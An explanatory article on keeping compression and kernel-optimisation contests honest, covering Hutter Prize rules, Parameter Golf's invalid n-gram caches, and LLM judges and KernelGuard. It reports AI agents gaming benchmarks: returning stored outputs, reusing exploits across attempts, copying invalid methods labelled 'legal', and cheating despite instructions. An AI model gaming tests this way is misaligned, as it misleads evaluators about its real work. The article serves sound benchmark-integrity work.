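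The Hutter Prize, which pays for better compression of an extract from Wikipedia, has used a sum like this since 2006. The first row below gives the sizes of Alexander Rhatushnyak's 2017 entry for enwik8, a 100 MB extract, as listed in the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The other two rows are hypothetical.

| Version | Compressed file (bytes) | Decompressor (bytes) | Total (bytes) |
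|---|---|---|---|
| The real entry | 15,242,496 | 42,448 | 15,284,944 |
| Compressed data moved into the decompressor | 0 | About 15,285,000 | About the same |
| Original text stored in the decompressor | 0 | Over 100,000,000 | Over 100,000,000 |

A larger decompressor can still reduce the total size. Rhatushnyak's entry of 21 August 2006 had a decompressor 171,436 bytes larger than the baseline's, but its compressed file was 722,790 bytes smaller. Nobody had to decide whether the extra bytes held general knowledge of English or pieces of the test file, because they counted toward the total either way.

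### The Hutter Prize's rules and record

The contest now uses enwik9, the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia dump from March 2006. Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive. The archive is a program that recreates enwik9 when it runs with no input. The score is

$$S = \text{size of the compressor} + \text{size of the archive}$$

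Restoring the text doesn't require the compressor, so this rule is stricter than necessary to stop the cheat above. But it limits how much an entrant can gain from months of searching for a good archive, because a small program has to produce that archive within the time limit.

Both programs must finish within $70{,}000/T$ hours, where $T$ is the computer's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. On one core of the contest's test laptop, this comes to about 49 hours. Each program may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no GPU.

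In April 2026, the prize's site listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and received €7,950. A new entry must beat the record by at least 1%, so it has to be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes. The winner receives €500,000 multiplied by the percentage improvement, which is about one euro for every 222 bytes saved.

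The rules allow a program that works on enwik9 and fails on every other file. The artifact claim covers only that file, so specialising for it isn't a substitution. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence that the program would compress other text well.

The total is an upper limit on the text's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) mentions this idea in the contest's theoretical background. No algorithm can calculate that length for every file, so an evaluator has no counterpart to the speed-of-light bound for GPU kernels and can't reject an entry just by showing that its total is impossibly small.

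### The round-trip test

The total means something only if the decompressor has no other source of data. To test this, the evaluator runs the archive on a clean system that doesn't contain the original, then checks the output. For a Linux entry, the commands might look like this:

```bash
docker run --network none --memory 10g --read-only \
  -v /test/archive9:/archive9:ro -v /test/output:/work \
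  -w /work ubuntu:22.04 /archive9
md5sum /test/output/data9
# should be e206c3450ac99950df65bf70ef61a12d
```

The last line is the official checksum of enwik9, a short code calculated from the file's contents. *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) lists it along with the file's exact size. The checksum is only 128 bits long, so the evaluator can check the output without putting a copy of the original on the test machine.

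Information can also reach the decompressor through channels that a simple count of file sizes would miss:

| Channel | How it can carry data | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| File names | A thousand empty files with 255-byte names hold 255,000 bytes | Accept one file and give it a fixed name |
| Command-line options | The entrant puts data in the command | Add the command's length to the total |
| Installed files | The program reads a dictionary or a copy of Wikipedia already on the machine | Use a clean system and trace the files opened |
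| Network | The program downloads the text | Disconnect it |
| Platform or clock | The data are in a specially designed language or in the time of the run | Fix the platform and vary the time |

The Hutter Prize adds the length of any options to the total and forbids input from other files, dictionaries or the network. It has no separate rule on file names, but it prescribes the archive's name, so entrants can't choose it.

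*Default Rules*, a list of loopholes from a site for writing the shortest possible programs, describes an extreme case of a platform that carries the data. A language called Nullary ignores every program, and its behavior depends only on the time of day and date. The entrant can submit zero bytes and wait until Nullary does what the task requires. A related contest with no time limit guards against this in its rules. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) requires hardware, an operating system and a programming language that were not designed to improve a ranking.

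Testing a compressor on a file as large as enwik9 can take days. Mahoney (2021) posted a log of a test in which the program cmix-hp took 52 hours and 37 minutes to compress enwik9, used 6.9 GB of memory and left 29.5 GB of temporary files. Mahoney expected decompression to take another two days.

### How predictions become compressed files

No program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. *Data Compression Explained* points out that how far a particular file can shrink depends on a model of which data are likely. A model that predicts the data better therefore gives a smaller file.

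*Arithmetic coding* turns the predictions into bits. Suppose a language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it among all the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities.
3. Keep the part that belongs to the actual next token, and repeat from step 2 until the text ends.
4. Store a number inside the final interval.

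The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions and finds the part that contains the stored number. That part identifies the first token, which the decoder adds to the context before predicting the second.

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the final interval has a width of 0.1. Picking out a number in it takes about $-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.3$ bits, apart from a small overhead. In general, a token with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text gives *bits per byte*:

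$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p_t}{\text{bytes of text}}$$

Lower scores are better. Counting bytes instead of tokens lets us compare models that split the text differently. The Hutter Prize record is 0.89 bits per byte, including the size of the programs.

The decoder's predictions must exactly match the compressor's, because even a small rounding difference can make it decode the wrong token and corrupt everything after it. *cmix-obias*, a Hutter Prize entry, includes a three-second test of two processor instructions whose approximate results can vary between chips. Its developer checked that the full archive decoded correctly on one machine and that these instructions gave the same results on a newer one. If a submission fails to decode correctly, the cause can therefore be a hardware difference rather than cheating.

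### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Contests for language models usually skip creating a compressed file. The evaluation program instead calculates how many bits arithmetic coding would need from the probability the model gave each correct token. This is much faster, but the result is correct only if the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1.

Suppose there are four possible tokens, and a program reports a probability of 0.7 for whichever one turns out to be correct. Its claimed code length is $-\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.51$ bits per token. Checking only the correct token's probability wouldn't raise suspicion, because 0.7 is an ordinary value. But the program would have reported 0.7 for any of the other three if that one had been correct, so its probabilities add up to 2.8 instead of 1.

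*Kraft's inequality* shows that this can't work. If a decoder can read a code without ambiguity, the code's lengths $\ell_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \leq 1$$

Here the sum is $4 \times 2^{-0.51} \approx 2.8$, so no decodable code has these lengths. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but the problem remains when the tokens are coded together. There are $4^{100} = 2^{200}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. By the program's figures, 52 bits are enough for any of them, but there are fewer than $2^{53}$ bit strings of that length or shorter.

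Dividing the probabilities by 2.8 makes them add up to 1. Each token then has a probability of 0.25 and takes 2 bits to encode, so the program predicted no better than random guessing.

### Parameter Golf

This mistake affected many entries in Parameter Golf, an open contest that OpenAI (2026) ran from 18 March to 30 April. Entrants trained a small language model to predict web text from the FineWeb dataset. The weights and training code could total at most 16 MB, and training had to finish within ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

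According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a copy of the contest's questions and answers, the limit was exactly 16,000,000 bytes. The code counted at full size and the weights at compressed size. Evaluation had a separate ten-minute limit and no network access. A program could use training data during evaluation only if the data fitted within the 16 MB.

The organisers also looked closely at any entry that changed how the text was split into tokens. A program that overcounts the bytes in each token by 5% lowers its score by almost 5%, from 1.10 to about 1.05, without improving its predictions.

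OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people. The supplied baseline scored about 1.22 bits per byte. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed the submissions and found 61 scores that OpenAI had verified, the best of which was 1.058 at the deadline.

Some of the improvement came from changes to the evaluation, which the organisers encouraged. The baseline cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the tokens at the start of each block had almost no context. Entrants instead moved the window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 with the same model. The method is legitimate because a decoder would already have the earlier text.

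### Why hashed caches scored far below one

In late March, entries began to report much lower scores. One entry (RoyiRa, 2026) reported 0.1003, although its neural network alone scored 1.127. Another (AnirudhRahul, 2026) reported 0.0498. At that rate, text would shrink to about 1/160 of its size, compared with 1/9 for the Hutter Prize record. The two contests use different text, but a gap this large should make an evaluator suspicious.

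These entries used an *n-gram cache*, which records how often each token followed each short sequence of tokens. If "terms and" has appeared ten times, nine of them before "conditions", the cache gives "conditions" a probability of 0.9. Predicting from such counts is an old and respectable method.

To save memory, the entrants stored the counts in hashed tables. A formula assigns each sequence to one of a fixed number of counters, and unrelated sequences often share a counter. One table counts how often the context appeared, and another counts how often the context and the next token appeared together. The program divides the second count by the first to estimate the token's probability. Sharing inflates the counts, so a token that has never followed the context can still get a high probability. If the program looks up only the correct token, this error stays hidden, because the program never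 computes the equally high probabilities that the wrong tokens would have received.

This program builds such a cache from random tokens, where there is nothing to learn:

```python
import math, random
V, BUCKETS = 1024, 4096
context, pair = [0] * BUCKETS, [0] * BUCKETS
def bucket(*tokens):
    return hash(tokens) % BUCKETS
def p(a, b, c):                  # claimed chance that c follows a, b
    seen = context[bucket(a, b)]
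    return min(pair[bucket(a, b, c)], seen) / seen
text = [random.randrange(V) for _ in range(100_000)]
for a, b, c in zip(text, text[1:], text[2:]):
    context[bucket(a, b)] += 1
    pair[bucket(a, b, c)] += 1
claimed = total = valid = 0
for _ in range(500):
    a, b, c = (random.randrange(V) for _ in range(3))
    s = sum(p(a, b, t) for t in range(V))
    claimed -= math.log2(p(a, b, c)) / 500
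    total += s / 500
    valid -= math.log2(p(a, b, c) / s) / 500
print(f"{claimed:.1f} bits, sum {total:.0f}, {valid:.1f} bits")
```

With 1,024 equally likely tokens, no method whose probabilities sum to 1 can average below 10 bits per token. The cache's reported average is about 0.2 bits because its probabilities sum to roughly 900. Dividing each probability by that sum raises the average to about 10 bits.

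A smaller table further improves the claimed score because more sequences share each counter. AnirudhRahul noticed that smaller tables tended to do better and chose one with only 32,768 counters, partly so that a cache built from the training data would fit in the 16 MB. The improvement was a warning sign, because a valid cache should usually get worse as unrelated sequences are mixed together. The entry came with a careful list of the rules it followed, including a single pass through the text and no access to future tokens, but none of them covered whether the probabilities added up to 1.

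An organiser, valerio-oai, disallowed RoyiRa's entry and referred to a longer discussion of hashed caches. The ruling was that these caches don't renormalise correctly and "look ahead to the target token to mix probabilities". The second fault arises when a submission checks whether the cache contains the correct token before deciding how much to trust the cache. A decoder can't make that check because it doesn't yet have the correct token.

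In *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, Idan3011 (2026) tried to fix the first problem by looking up all 1,024 tokens, and reported a score of 0.3922. AnirudhRahul found that the program still divided by the wrong total and reran it with the right one. The score rose to 1.51, worse than the neural network's 1.148 without the cache. Idan3011 withdrew the entry the same day. The code contained a step for normalising the probabilities, so a reviewer who checked only that the step existed would have passed it.

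Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 because they suspected test-data leakage. Faulty probabilities are another likely explanation for many of these scores. Some scores above the cutoff could have the same fault, since earlier versions of Idan3011's program scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The cutoff may therefore be too low to support one of the study's main conclusions, that n-gram methods were the clearest way to improve an already strong entry.

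### Learning from the test text in the right order

A program can also be invalid because it learns from test text before being scored on it. The program in aamodbhatt (2026) went through the text twice, building a cache on the first pass and using it to rescore some of the early text on the second. It scored 0.118, against 1.16 for the neural network. valerio-oai closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had already learned from.

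The organisers did allow *score-first* adaptation. One accepted entry, by samacqua, scored a section of a document, then trained a small set of extra weights on that section before moving on to the next. It reset the weights at the end of each document. A decoder could do the same, because it would have recovered each section before it had to train on it. The extra weights don't count towards the 16 MB, since the decoder can rebuild them from text it already has.

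Maio's *Return to the Competition* shows how much a score can depend on whether a method learns from tokens before or after scoring them. Maio used SLOT, which leaves the model unchanged but fits a small correction for each window of text. The standard version fits the correction to the same 96 tokens it then scores, and it reached 0.7406 (lower is better). When Maio let it learn only from tokens it had already scored, it reached 1.1775. Maio describes this as a small improvement over using no correction, but the reported score without a correction is better, at 1.1602.

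| Method | What each prediction depends on | Could a decoder repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window | Earlier text | Yes |
| Score-first adaptation | Earlier text | Yes |
| Cache that checks the correct token first | The token it is predicting | No |
| Second pass over the text | Text that the decoder doesn't have yet | No |
| Standard SLOT | The 96 tokens it is scoring | No |

An evaluator can test for this by changing one token in the text and running the program again. The full set of probabilities at that position and at every earlier one should stay the same. According to Maio, another entrant used a test like this to show that standard SLOT depends on tokens it shouldn't have seen yet.

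The harness could also prevent the problem by supplying one token at a time. The submission would return a probability for every possible next token, and the harness would check that the probabilities sum to one before revealing the correct token. This is slower than scoring many positions at once, but the harness could do it on just a sample of the text. Encoding a short passage and decoding it in a clean process would test the same thing directly.

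### Objections to the ban

Maio had just published an article about reaching 0.9642 with an n-gram cache when the organisers issued their ban on 27 March. Maio calls the ban retroactive and complains that entrants couldn't tell where they stood because the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 19 March. Maio also quotes the rules as saying that evaluation methods were unrestricted, and the contest's Q&A did encourage "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies".

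The complaint about timing is reasonable because Maio was paying for GPU time and had almost run out of money. But freedom to choose an evaluation method doesn't make an impossible set of probabilities valid. The contest scored bits per byte, and if a program's probabilities add up to more than 1, its score doesn't show that it can encode the text in that many bits. The organisers could have avoided much of the dispute by stating at the start that a decoder must be able to repeat every prediction.

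### Reproducing records and copying mistakes

OpenAI says it independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. The short time limits made this affordable. Maio paid $21.52 an hour for a machine, so ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation would cost about $7.

Retraining can expose weights that came from somewhere else, but it doesn't show that the scoring is valid. RoyiRa's three runs scored 0.1003, 0.1002 and 0.1003, so anyone who reran the code would probably have got nearly the same meaningless score.

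Honest results can also be hard to reproduce when the limit is set in minutes. Maio rented machines with the same type of GPU in different places and found that one took 91 milliseconds per training step and another took 216. In ten minutes, the faster machine could train on about 2.4 times as much data.

At its busiest, the contest received hundreds of submissions a day. The organisers couldn't read them all, so they built a bot based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag submissions for human review. OpenAI doesn't report how often the bot was wrong.

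Most entrants used coding agents too. OpenAI says that when an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept developing it. The project's public history contains examples. On 26 March, another entrant's notes described aamodbhatt's two-pass method as probably legal and gave n-gram caches priority over improving the model. On 28 March, the day after the ban, a code change written with Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied RoyiRa's cache, with the label "proven +0.1 BPB, legal".

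Because entrants built on each other's code, one fault could affect a series of submissions. A later update by cocohearts, *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, left out three entries because of doubts about their validity or origin. An entrant replied that a newer submission built on one of the three had fixed the fault and should still count. To check a claim like that, a reviewer has to find which submission introduced the fault and test each one built on it separately.

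## Automated reviewers and combinations of checks

A popular contest gets more submissions than its organisers can read, so many evaluators first use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that reads the submissions and checks whether each one breaks the rules. Parameter Golf's organisers used a bot this way. An LLM judge can detect a fake that nobody has written a rule for. But when most submissions are honest, even a small error rate can mean that many of the submissions it flags are honest.

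### What the judge sees and what it can answer

Evaluators give their judges quite different material. *InferenceBench* (2026), for example, has AI agents try to make a language model run faster on a server. Its judge looks for offences on a list, such as returning prewritten text or sending the work to an outside service.

| Evaluator | What the judge sees | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tehrani and colleagues | The kernel, with a list of known fakes | A known kind of fake, or "unknown category" |
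| Hari and colleagues | The code, the reference program, performance data and a report on the work the task requires | No issues, minor issues or gaming |
| Zhang and colleagues | The code, the reference program, and its speed and memory use relative to PyTorch | Legitimate, speed hack, memory hack, both, or uncertain |
| *InferenceBench* | The run's results, the code that starts the server and the agent's transcript | Honest or flagged |

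The labels a judge can choose from affect its verdict. A judge limited to "honest" and "cheating" has to classify a harmless bug as one or the other, so a middle label is useful.

The wording of the judge's question matters even more. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the kernel computes the same mathematical function as the reference. A wrapper around cuBLAS does, so a judge that follows this prompt should call it legitimate. If the artifact claim excludes library calls, the prompt has to include that restriction.

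A judge also reads text that the submitter wrote. A comment that describes a copied result as "the fused kernel's output" could mislead the judge, so removing comments first is sensible.

### Turning a finding into a rule

KernelGuard, the integrity layer that Baslak and colleagues added to GPU contests, combines static rules written by experts, cautious lower limits on running time, and an LLM judge that can use tools. When the judge is highly confident that it has found an exploit, the finding is turned into a rule. The rule takes less compute than the judge, gives the same result every time, and lets a person see exactly why a submission was rejected.

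Suppose a judge spots the fake ReLU from an earlier section, which returned its input unchanged when the tensor had the test's dimensions. This program turns the finding into a rule against returning an input:

```python
import ast
def returns_input(source):
    f = ast.parse(source).body[0]
    inputs = {a.arg for a in f.args.args}
    return any(isinstance(n, ast.Return) and isinstance(n.value, ast.Name)
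               and n.value.id in inputs for n in ast.walk(f))
fake = """def forward(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):
        return x
    return fast_relu(x)"""
variant = fake.replace("return x\n", "return x[:]\n")
honest = """def forward(x):
    relu_in_place(x)
    return x"""
for code in (fake, variant, honest):
    print(returns_input(code))
```

It prints `True`, `False` and `True`. The rule catches the original fake, misses a version with three extra characters, and rejects a legitimate kernel that overwrites its input with the answer.

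Static rules often raise false alarms like this one, so the evaluator should test a new rule on submissions that people have already reviewed. The released tool, *KernelGuard*, has an audit mode for this. It takes files of known answers and manual reviews and can compare the detector's old results with its new ones.

An automated reviewer can also write tests for the flaws it suspects. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an audit in which OpenAI's o3-mini examined three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's single-operation tasks and wrote a test case for every suspected flaw. One kernel that KernelBench had accepted could read uninitialized memory. According to Zhang and colleagues, these tests showed that KernelBench had overestimated correctness on those tasks by 31%. Such a test is better evidence than the reviewer's opinion because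 anyone can run it and see whether the kernel fails.

Many systems still lack such safeguards. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compares current kernel-writing agents and finds one whose verification rules came from earlier failures and another that depends on people to enforce its rules. A third, KernelFalcon, relies on a test harness that a language model wrote.

### Three filters on 59 problems

Hari and colleagues measured how much such filters change a benchmark's results. They gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the same 59 KernelBench problems, chosen mainly for their importance to language models. Each model worked with and without µCUTLASS, a compact language that compiles to CUTLASS code, and with and without guidance based on the speed-of-light bound. An agent had 40 attempts at each problem, for a total of 2,360 in each configuration.

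After the runs, three detectors examined the attempts:

- **Cost ceiling.** This flags a running time more than 10% below the speed-of-light bound. The bound assumes FP16, a fast 16-bit format, because agents were allowed to use it inside their kernels.
- **LLM detector.** This is the judge in the table above. The report on the required work helps it notice when a kernel leaves something out.
- **Library-only detector.** This checks the kernel names in the profiler's log and flags an attempt if every one belongs to a library. The LLM detector has to catch fakes that also run a custom kernel.

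With µCUTLASS and no guidance, GPT-5-mini's kernels were on average 1.27 times as fast as PyTorch. Without the library-only filter, which removed solutions that only combined PyTorch operators, the average would have been 2.28.

GPT-5.2 in the same configuration averaged 2.85 with filtering and 5.34 without it. Most of this gap came from attempts that the LLM detector labelled as gaming. GPT-5.2 returned constant or stored outputs far more often than the weaker models, with 104 to 139 flags for this behavior in each of its configurations.

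Hari and colleagues don't report how often the LLM detector was wrong, so the 2.85 is less certain than it looks. They were also strict in places. For example, they counted a kernel as gaming if it relabelled a matrix's rows and columns instead of moving the data, although they acknowledge that some programs could use that output.

The check against the physical speed bound rarely flagged a kernel because most gaming attempts weren't fast enough to beat the bound. For example, a kernel that skips a small step, such as adding a bias, still does the time-consuming multiplication. Kernels running exactly at the bound would have averaged 7.46 times PyTorch's speed, so even the unfiltered average of 5.34 times was physically possible.

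Once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to keep it. The LLM detector therefore labelled original and inherited gaming separately. An exploit that first appears in an agent's third attempt can produce 38 flags, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how many times an agent found a new way to cheat.

Inheritance also affects the filtered results because the detectors ran only after the agents had finished. An agent could therefore spend most of its 40 attempts refining an exploit. If the harness had rejected the exploit at once, the agent might have written a faster legitimate kernel. Gao and colleagues make such checks part of the benchmark's specification instead of leaving them to a later review of the leaderboard. However, an agent that gets immediate feedback can also learn what the detector misses.

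Hari and colleagues also used an LLM judge on the kernels Sakana AI had published. For each problem, the judge started with the fastest correct kernel and moved to the next fastest after each rejection. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted one for 52 of the 57 problems that had any. Checking only the fastest kernel would have left many problems without an acceptable one.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

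It would be much simpler to forbid cheating in the prompt. Hari and colleagues tried this by repeating the GPT-5-mini runs with instructions against library-only solutions and gaming:

| Configuration | Library-only flags, before and after | Gaming flags, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 113 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| With µCUTLASS | 345 → 51 | 50 → 95 |
| With guidance | 15 → 10 | 3 → 11 |
| With both | 63 → 26 | 35 → 19 |

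Library-only flags fell by 82% overall, but gaming flags rose from 97 to 126. An agent that can't fall back on PyTorch may look for another shortcut, but the rise could also have simpler causes. An attempt that was both library-only and gaming counted only as library-only, so the first count could have left out gaming that showed up in the second. Attempts also inherit exploits, so one or two problems could account for the whole increase from 50 to 95.

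The exact counts also need some caution. The paper says the pipeline removed 7 to 314 attempts per configuration, which doesn't fit the 345 library-only flags in its table.

Either way, 221 attempts were flagged despite the instructions, so the detectors were still necessary. Stricter wording worked much better in *ImpossibleBench*, where it nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks. The effect of an instruction evidently depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator has to check how well it worked.

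Agents may also notice whether anyone enforces the instruction. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on agents that shared a memory, could see what happened to the others, and concluded that nobody was enforcing the ban. The article says the instruction "failed entirely", which seems too strong if 86% of the agents didn't cheat.

### KernelGuard's before-and-after count

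The best evidence from live contests comes from Baslak and colleagues. Over 32 days, three contests for AMD GPU code received 182,798 submissions. Before KernelGuard was introduced, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions were hacked (3.45%). Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 were (0.37%). At the earlier rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked.

The drop is far too large to be chance, but a detector's own count can fall for several reasons. If $\pi$ is the true share of hacked submissions, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest submissions that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

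$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

When a detector blocks their exploit, entrants may stop cheating, which lowers $\pi$, or rewrite the exploit until the detector misses it, which lowers $s$. With no false alarms and a constant true rate of 3.45%, a fall in $s$ from 100% to 11% would by itself lower the measured rate to 0.37%. That extreme is unlikely, but a mixture of the two effects is quite plausible.

Other things can also change during a contest. Some entrants leave, and those who remain may already have a good, legitimate kernel to improve. A single agent can submit the same exploit hundreds of times, so banning or fixing that agent could remove a large share of the exploit submissions.

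The organisers could estimate how much cheating remains by having people read a random sample of the later submissions, including those that KernelGuard accepted. Finding no hacks in a sample of 86 would make a true rate of 3.45% unlikely at the 95% level. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.37% would take about 800 submissions with no hacks. The organisers could also submit rewritten versions of known exploits and count how many are accepted.

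One way to test whether KernelGuard caused the drop is to switch it on for a random half of the entrants, then have reviewers examine a sample of submissions from each half without knowing which half they came from. This would separate KernelGuard's effect from changes that happen anyway, although entrants who share code would make the difference between the halves less clear.

### Two judges and 453 kernels

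Zhang and colleagues used LLM judges to look for what their tests had missed. They took the 453 kernels that had passed all four versions of the inputs and still beat PyTorch with TF32 on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each kernel separately, with the same prompt:

| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude flagged it** | 6 | 8 |
| **Claude didn't** | 34 | 405 |

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, mainly because both accepted most of them. Of the 48 kernels that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only six. These counts give a *Cohen's kappa* of about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges in *InferenceBench* had a kappa of 0.82, probably because they had a list of specific offences to look for and could read what the agent had done.

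These are the six kernels that both judges flagged:

| Task | Author | Speedup | Objection | After manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3× | Matches targets to rows instead of columns | Hack |
| Running products | GPT-5.5 | 4.3× | Stops when the product reaches zero | Hack |
| Convolution and five more steps | GPT-5.5 | 2.2× | Assumes at most 64 channels | Legitimate |
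| Vision Transformer | GPT-5.5 | 1.7× | Assumes vectors of at most 128 numbers | Legitimate |
| NetVLAD, which summarises image features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1× | Divides by a constant instead of the vector's length | Hack |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02× | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers | Hack |

The paper sometimes refers to six confirmed hacks, but its own review cleared the two with fixed dimensions, because KernelBench allows kernels to specialise this way. The judges had flagged those two because their prompt mistakenly asked for code that works on inputs of any shape.

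Even "hack" is a harsh word for some of the other four. The hinge-loss kernel could easily be an honest indexing error. The NetVLAD constant is exact unless one of the 32 groups of features is empty. In the LSTM task, the reference starts from new random numbers on each run, so there is no single right answer to compare a submission with.

Four hacks in 453 kernels is also a minimum, because a kernel counted only if both judges agreed. Zhang and colleagues describe the eight kernels that only Claude flagged as containing incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance, and by that description these kernels are wrong too. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 separate flags were for unusual cases, such as how a kernel treats invalid numbers.

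For the four remaining kernels, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels had the same fault. This is encouraging, but a second try might have avoided some of the faults anyway, and hiding the dimensions also removes information that legitimate kernels use to run faster.

### How often a flag is right

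Suppose a judge catches 95% of hacked submissions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. At the rate in the AMD contests before KernelGuard, 345 of every 10,000 submissions are hacked:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 328 | 17 | 345 |
| Honest | 483 | 9,172 | 9,655 |

The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0345}{0.95 \times 0.0345 + 0.05 \times 0.9655} \approx 0.40$$

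So about 60% of the flagged submissions are honest, even though the judge classifies 95% of all submissions correctly, because honest submissions far outnumber dishonest ones. As cheating becomes rarer, a flag becomes weaker grounds for rejection. If cheating fell to 0.37% of submissions, only about 7% of the flags would be correct.

For 90% of flags to be right at the original rate, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about 0.4% of honest submissions. Establishing that takes a large sample. In *InferenceBench*, people labelled 50 runs and found that the judge missed one violation and wrongly flagged no honest runs. This is a good result, but even 50 honest runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%.

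Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. These figures assume that each has the error rates above and that their errors are independent:

| Reject when | Hacks caught | Honest submissions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge objects | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Either of two objects | 99.75% | 9.75% | 27% |
| Both object | 90.25% | 0.25% | 93% |

Real judges are less independent than this. In the audit of 453 kernels, the two judges had the same prompt, so both objected to the same two legitimate kernels.

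Two checks are less likely to fail together if they are of different kinds. If a judge flags a kernel for returning its input unchanged, the harness can run the kernel on negative numbers. If the judge flags a custom kernel's result as unused, ghost replay can test that. When the judge's reading of the code is wrong, the experiment is unlikely to confirm it.

Rejecting a submission if it fails any one of several checks catches more fakes, but each check adds false alarms. An evaluator should therefore reject automatically only on checks that almost never flag a genuine submission, and use the others to decide which submissions need a closer look.

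### Human review and appeals

On the 141,800 submissions before KernelGuard, the judge in this example would have raised about 11,500 flags. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 950 hours. Organisers can reduce this by starting with submissions that would win a prize or rank highly, since a fake near the bottom of the table does little harm.

The *KernelGuard* code repository (SinatrasC) describes a strict setting as a "higher-recall review mode". Such a setting catches more hacks but usually raises more false alarms. It makes sense for choosing which submissions people should read, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

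Sometimes it takes very little expertise to question an entry. Twinkle writes that the user who had submitted the cached eigendecomposition entry saw its lead and asked how it had got so far ahead. The file's name also contained the word "reuse".

People also need to check the judge's reasoning. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, written by an entrant in a kernel-writing challenge run by METR, describes a false alarm. The task was to write a fast prefix sum, or running total, and Claude reviewed the entries. The entrant added `num_stages=2`, an ordinary Triton setting that can hide delays in reading memory. Claude wrote that the code was legitimate and that it found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system flagged the entry for reward hacking and barred it from the leaderboard.

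The new setting hadn't helped, as the entry processed about 423,000 numbers per second, down from about 430,000. We have only the entrant's account, but the contradiction suggests that the fault lay somewhere between the review and the final verdict. A harness could catch such errors by holding back any verdict that doesn't match its explanation. The entrant noticed the problem only because the system displayed the review, and could then file a bug report with steps to reproduce it.

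A fair procedure would treat a flag as a reason to delay a result, not as proof of cheating. The organiser would tell the entrant which rule the submission seems to break and which lines of code are suspect, run an experiment if one could settle the question, and let a person decide. If the entrant appeals, someone who hasn't seen the first decision should review the case. An entrant with a kernel that follows the rules can often resolve the flag easily, for example by explaining what an unusual setting does.

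Showing entrants the exact rule also helps cheats get around it. An organiser can limit this by explaining the evidence in each case without publishing the whole detector, and by testing later versions of the same submission more thoroughly.
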